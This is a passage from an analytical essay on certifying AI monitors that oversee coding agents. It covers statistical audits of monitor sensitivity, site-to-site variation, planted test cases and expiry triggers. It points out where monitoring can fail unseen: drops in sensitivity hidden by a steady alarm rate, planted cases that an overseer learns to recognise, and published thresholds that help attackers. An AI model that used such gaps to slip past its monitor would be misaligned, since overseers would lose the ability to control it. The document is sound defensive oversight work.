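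A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider's first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Installing an unchanged system at another company for the same purpose would not normally count as one. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but this post-market monitoring detects a poor transfer only after the system is in use.

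### Version, threshold and scope

A certificate has to identify exactly what the evaluators tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for agents that modify their own prompts, tools or memory. Each proposed update must be frozen before anyone draws the sample used to test it. If developers use the results to adjust the update, they need a fresh sample. The same rule would work for an overseer, whose certificate would name the model version, the prompt and any probe weights.

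The certificate should also state the alert threshold, because the tuned versions of Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity.

Every update to the overseer needs a new test. A provider could reduce this testing by agreeing in advance which updates need only a short comparison with the old version, as in the FDA's change control plans. But small losses can accumulate. If each update is allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the version before it, ten updates could lower an overseer's sensitivity from 90% to 70% without it failing a test. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version, and requires a separate test before anyone replaces the reference.

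The certificate must also state where it applies. Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence connecting the tests to those limits. For an overseer, the list should also include the models it oversees. Lonkar asks for a new calibration sample for each update to an agent, because the update may change the agent's style in ways that affect the evaluator's accuracy.

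A certificate would have to state numerical limits, such as the longest input tested. This requirement is an inference from cases like DeepMind's linear probe, which failed on long prompts. The limits would serve the same purpose as the operating limits that the Ariane 5 inquiry called for.

The amount of data needed to cover another overseen model depends on the guarantee. Landesberg and Narayan's check uses 50 to 200 labelled answers. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores within fixed limits but needs far more data. Even a single test with a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence needs about 2,400 cases to measure an agent's improvement and about 9,600 to measure the evaluator's error. Lonkar tested the method only in simulation.

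### Results by site and the assumption behind them

A certificate should report how an overseer's performance differs between sites, because a buyer can't tell from an average what to expect at the next one. Debray and colleagues' 19-item checklist for studies that draw on several hospitals or data sources covers these differences for models. The certificate should also give each site's dates, sample size and rule for labelling a case as bad. Without the labelling rule, two providers could report different figures for the same overseer on the same cases, as could happen with the three definitions of sepsis.

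Most of the work is in labelling. Debray and colleagues warn that even samples larger than the recommended 100 positive and 100 negative cases can give imprecise results. With 100 bad actions at a site, a sensitivity estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If 1% of actions are bad, finding 100 at each of eight sites means labelling about 80,000 actions.

AI could do some of the labelling. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million over 18 months to develop a panel of language models that grades radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The panel will cover about a million exams, at roughly $1.29 each, while studies with human readers cover only a few hundred cases. It will also compare results across care settings, equipment makers and patient groups. Radiologists will review large disagreements.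 Language models often make the same mistakes, so people should also check some cases where the panel agrees.

The certificate must then explain why results from these sites should hold elsewhere. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to justify the link between the setting tested and the setting of use, including which relationships stay the same. The theory of distribution shift suggests that the certificate should state a separate assumption for each figure. For sensitivity, the provider might write that the figure holds if bad actions at the new site are of the same kinds as those in the tests and equally hard to recognise. The provider should report positive predictive value only alongside the assumed share of bad actions.

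Recording what the agents at the tested companies did takes almost no effort, but it may lose the provider customers. A company whose agents publish code to public repositories could see that no agents in the test did so, and conclude that the certificate does not cover its main risk.

### Local audits, passed cases and expiry

A local audit checks the overseer on labelled cases from the target setting. Such audits have wide support in medicine, despite the dispute over how much weight to give their results. Mukundan and colleagues would make the provider responsible for evidence of a system's general capabilities and the deployer responsible for showing that it works locally. According to Health Data Management, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to ask who else uses a device and whether those settings are comparable. At realistic sample sizes, a formal test of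 whether transfer has failed would rarely detect a failure, so the labels are better used to measure the overseer's performance.

The audit has to include cases that the overseer passed, because misses that nobody notices never enter the overseer's record. This requirement is an inference, but Schabacker makes a similar point about human reviewers. If a clinician glances at each X-ray after an AI system has read it, the hospital still does not know how often the clinician catches serious errors, so it has to audit the clinician's check too.

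Regularly sampling the actions a monitor passes detects change slowly. Suppose that 1% of actions are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them and flags 5% of harmless actions. About one in 940 of the actions it passes is then bad. A monthly sample of 1,000 passed actions would contain about one miss on average, or two if the monitor started missing twice as many bad actions. No one could tell that difference from chance in a single month, but over a year the totals would be about 13 and 25.

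A certificate also needs an expiry date. Van Calster and colleagues observe that every prediction model has one, although it is usually implicit. Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions to specify which changes call for revalidation, such as a new model, patient population or workflow. Institutions would also have to name someone with the power to suspend the system, and explain how they would reconsider past decisions.

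For an overseer, the evidence suggests these triggers:

- a new version of the overseer or of a model it oversees
- a new tool, language or type of task
- a change in the format of the logs or in the rule for labelling bad actions
- a marked change in the share of actions flagged
- a fixed date, even if nothing else appears to have changed

The alarm rate is easy to watch but can hide a serious failure. If agents take 10,000 actions a day, the monitor described above raises about 585 alarms, of which 90 are real. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would raise about 545, which is within normal daily variation. The drop would become clear within a week or so if the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, but a rise to 5.4% would hide it completely.

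Triggers can also be too sensitive. Each false alarm requires another audit, and suspending the monitor could leave agents unsupervised or stop their work.

### A worked certificate

The table shows what a certificate for a hypothetical monitor of coding agents might contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overseer | Version 3.2 with a fixed prompt; flags scores above 0.5 |
| Overseen models | Two named coding agents, with their versions |
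| Inputs | Shell commands and file edits, in sessions of up to 50,000 tokens |
| Bad action | One that two reviewers agree the user had not authorised |
| Tests | Eight companies, listed separately, January to June 2026 |
| Sensitivity | 90% on average; standard deviation between sites of 0.5 in log-odds |
| Range expected at a new site | 71% to 97% |
| Assumption | Unauthorised actions are of the same kinds, and as hard to recognise, as at the eight companies |
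| Before use | A local audit that includes passed actions |
| Expiry | Any listed change, or 12 months after the last test |

The average of 90% corresponds to log-odds of 2.20. If we ignore sampling error within sites, the standard error of that average is 0.5/√8, or about 0.18. The prediction-interval method used for clinical risk scores gives 2.20 ± 1.30 for a ninth company, which converts back to about 71% to 97%. If the company's agents took 1,000 bad actions a month, the monitor could miss about 30 to 290 of them.

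That calculation treats all the variation between sites as real. With only 100 bad actions per site, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.33. The real variation would then be about 0.37 and the interval about 77% to 96%. A certificate therefore has to give the number of bad actions found at each site so that readers can tell how much of the spread is due to chance.

Suppose the ninth company wants to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. If the true figure is 90%, the number of bad actions it needs is

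n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139.

If 1% of actions are bad, a random sample would need about 13,900 actions to include 139 bad ones. Labelling them at two minutes each would take a reviewer about 460 hours. If the monitor is less reliable, with a true sensitivity of 71%, the company would need 317 bad actions for the same precision, or about 31,700 actions in all.

The certificate's prediction interval contains about as much information as 40 bad actions from the new company would. If the company resembles the eight tested, it can combine the interval with its own data and will need about 99 bad actions instead of 139. If it does not resemble them, the combined estimate will be biased towards their average.

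### Stratified samples and planted cases

Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and weights the results to match each group's share of the traffic. Suppose the ninth company's agents take a million actions, of which 10,000 are bad. The monitor flags 9,000 of the bad actions and 49,500 harmless ones. It passes the other 941,500, including 1,000 bad ones.

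Sampling flagged and passed actions separately saves very little labeling, because the hard part is finding the actions the overseer should have flagged but passed. Even with the best split of the sample between the two groups, the auditors would have to label about 13,600 actions.

Sorting the passed actions by score can help more. Suppose the highest-scoring 5% of passed actions contain 80% of the misses. The best split is then about 640 flagged actions, 1,650 high-scoring passed actions and 3,630 lower-scoring ones, for a total of about 5,900, less than half the original number. Each action sampled from the lower-scoring group represents about 246 others, so a miss found there changes the estimate much more than one from the high-scoring group.

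Skipping the low-scoring actions could make the sensitivity estimate too high, even though auditors would expect to find only about one bad action among the 3,630. Without them, the estimate would come from 9,000 bad actions caught and 800 missed, a sensitivity of 92%. If the monitor had also given very low scores to 1,000 bad actions of an unfamiliar kind and passed them, its true sensitivity would be 82%, but the estimate would still be 92%. A random sample of 3,630 low-scoring actions would then contain about five bad ones, enough to reveal the problem.

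Planted test cases save more work. If the company inserts 139 actions it already knows are bad, it gets the same margin of error without searching for any. But it has to make sure the planted actions can't do any damage if the monitor passes them.

The bias comes from which test cases people choose to plant. Claude Code's monitor missed artificial attempts to leak data about a third as often as it missed dangerous actions from real sessions, so a company that relied on planted cases could greatly overrate its monitor. Planted cases may also share a template that the overseer learns to recognise.

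Planted cases are better suited to detecting change than to measuring sensitivity. A company could plant 50 cases a week from the same generator and investigate if the share caught fell sharply, while using a slower random sample to measure the actual sensitivity. The provider should not see the planted cases, since it could train the overseer to catch them.

### Objections

A small company may be unable to do any of this. It might have no reviewers to spare, and if only 0.1% of its agents' actions were bad, the random audit would grow to about 139,000 actions. Mukundan and colleagues accept that shared evidence from the provider can reduce duplicated work, though they say it cannot replace local justification. Small companies with similar agents could also share the cost of a reviewer.

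A smaller audit is still useful. If 1% of actions are bad, labelling 3,000 random actions would turn up about 30 bad ones. If the monitor had caught 27 of them, the audit alone would give a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 73% to 98%, almost as wide as the certificate's. Combining the audit with the certificate would narrow the interval to roughly 80% to 95%. A company that can't do an audit could plan for the bottom of the certificate's range, assuming that the monitor misses 29% of bad actions instead of 10%.

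A more serious worry is that a certificate would make people less careful, as the guidance unit's earlier qualification made Ariane 5's engineers. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. Buyers may remember only the 90% figure, and the provider has a strong incentive to encourage this.

Displaying the range more prominently than the average would help, but some companies will fall outside even a correct range. Among 100 new companies like the eight tested, about two or three would probably have a sensitivity below 71%. A provider could also report only its best sites. If it tested 12 companies and reported the best eight, a true average of about 87% would appear as 90%, with a narrower spread. The provider should therefore register its sites before testing and report the results from all of them. These rules make a misleading certificate harder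 to produce, but a buyer may still read only the first figure.

Confidentiality is the easiest objection to answer. Agents' logs can contain customers' data, source code and passwords, which a company could not send to an outside certifier, but the certifier needs only the sampling method and counts, such as 125 bad actions caught out of 139. The company can label the actions itself while an auditor checks some of the labels on site.

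The provider also has details to keep secret, since publishing the exact threshold and the list of weak spots could help attackers. It could give those details to customers under contract and publish the rest. Buyers still need to know which kinds of input the overseer handles badly, because a certificate that left them out would be dangerous.

### Who could issue it

A provider that certified its own overseer would have an interest in the result. Two AI developers have given outsiders closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026) names METR,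 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors like these could verify parts of a certificate that outsiders cannot see, such as which version the developer tested, whether it chose the threshold before seeing the results, and whether it left out any sites. They could safely remove a customer's name from their report, but not the results for the worst site, because that would make the certificate misleading. Delays also matter, because a report that arrives after the overseen model has been replaced may describe a combination that nobody uses any more.

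But embedded assessors work inside the developer, which is only one setting and probably an unusual one. A developer's own engineers use its agents differently from how a bank or hospital does. Measuring how much an overseer's reliability varies between sites requires an organisation that can collect comparable results from many customers.

ECRI's planned work with hospitals is a possible model. Health Data Management reports that ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI. An equivalent for AI overseers could combine audits and reports of misses from many companies, and warn them all when one finds a new kind of failure.

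Whoever issues the certificate also has to learn when it should expire. An embedded assessor would probably hear about a new version of the overseer, but might never hear that a customer's agents had started a new kind of work. The customer would have to report that, and might then have to pay for another audit.
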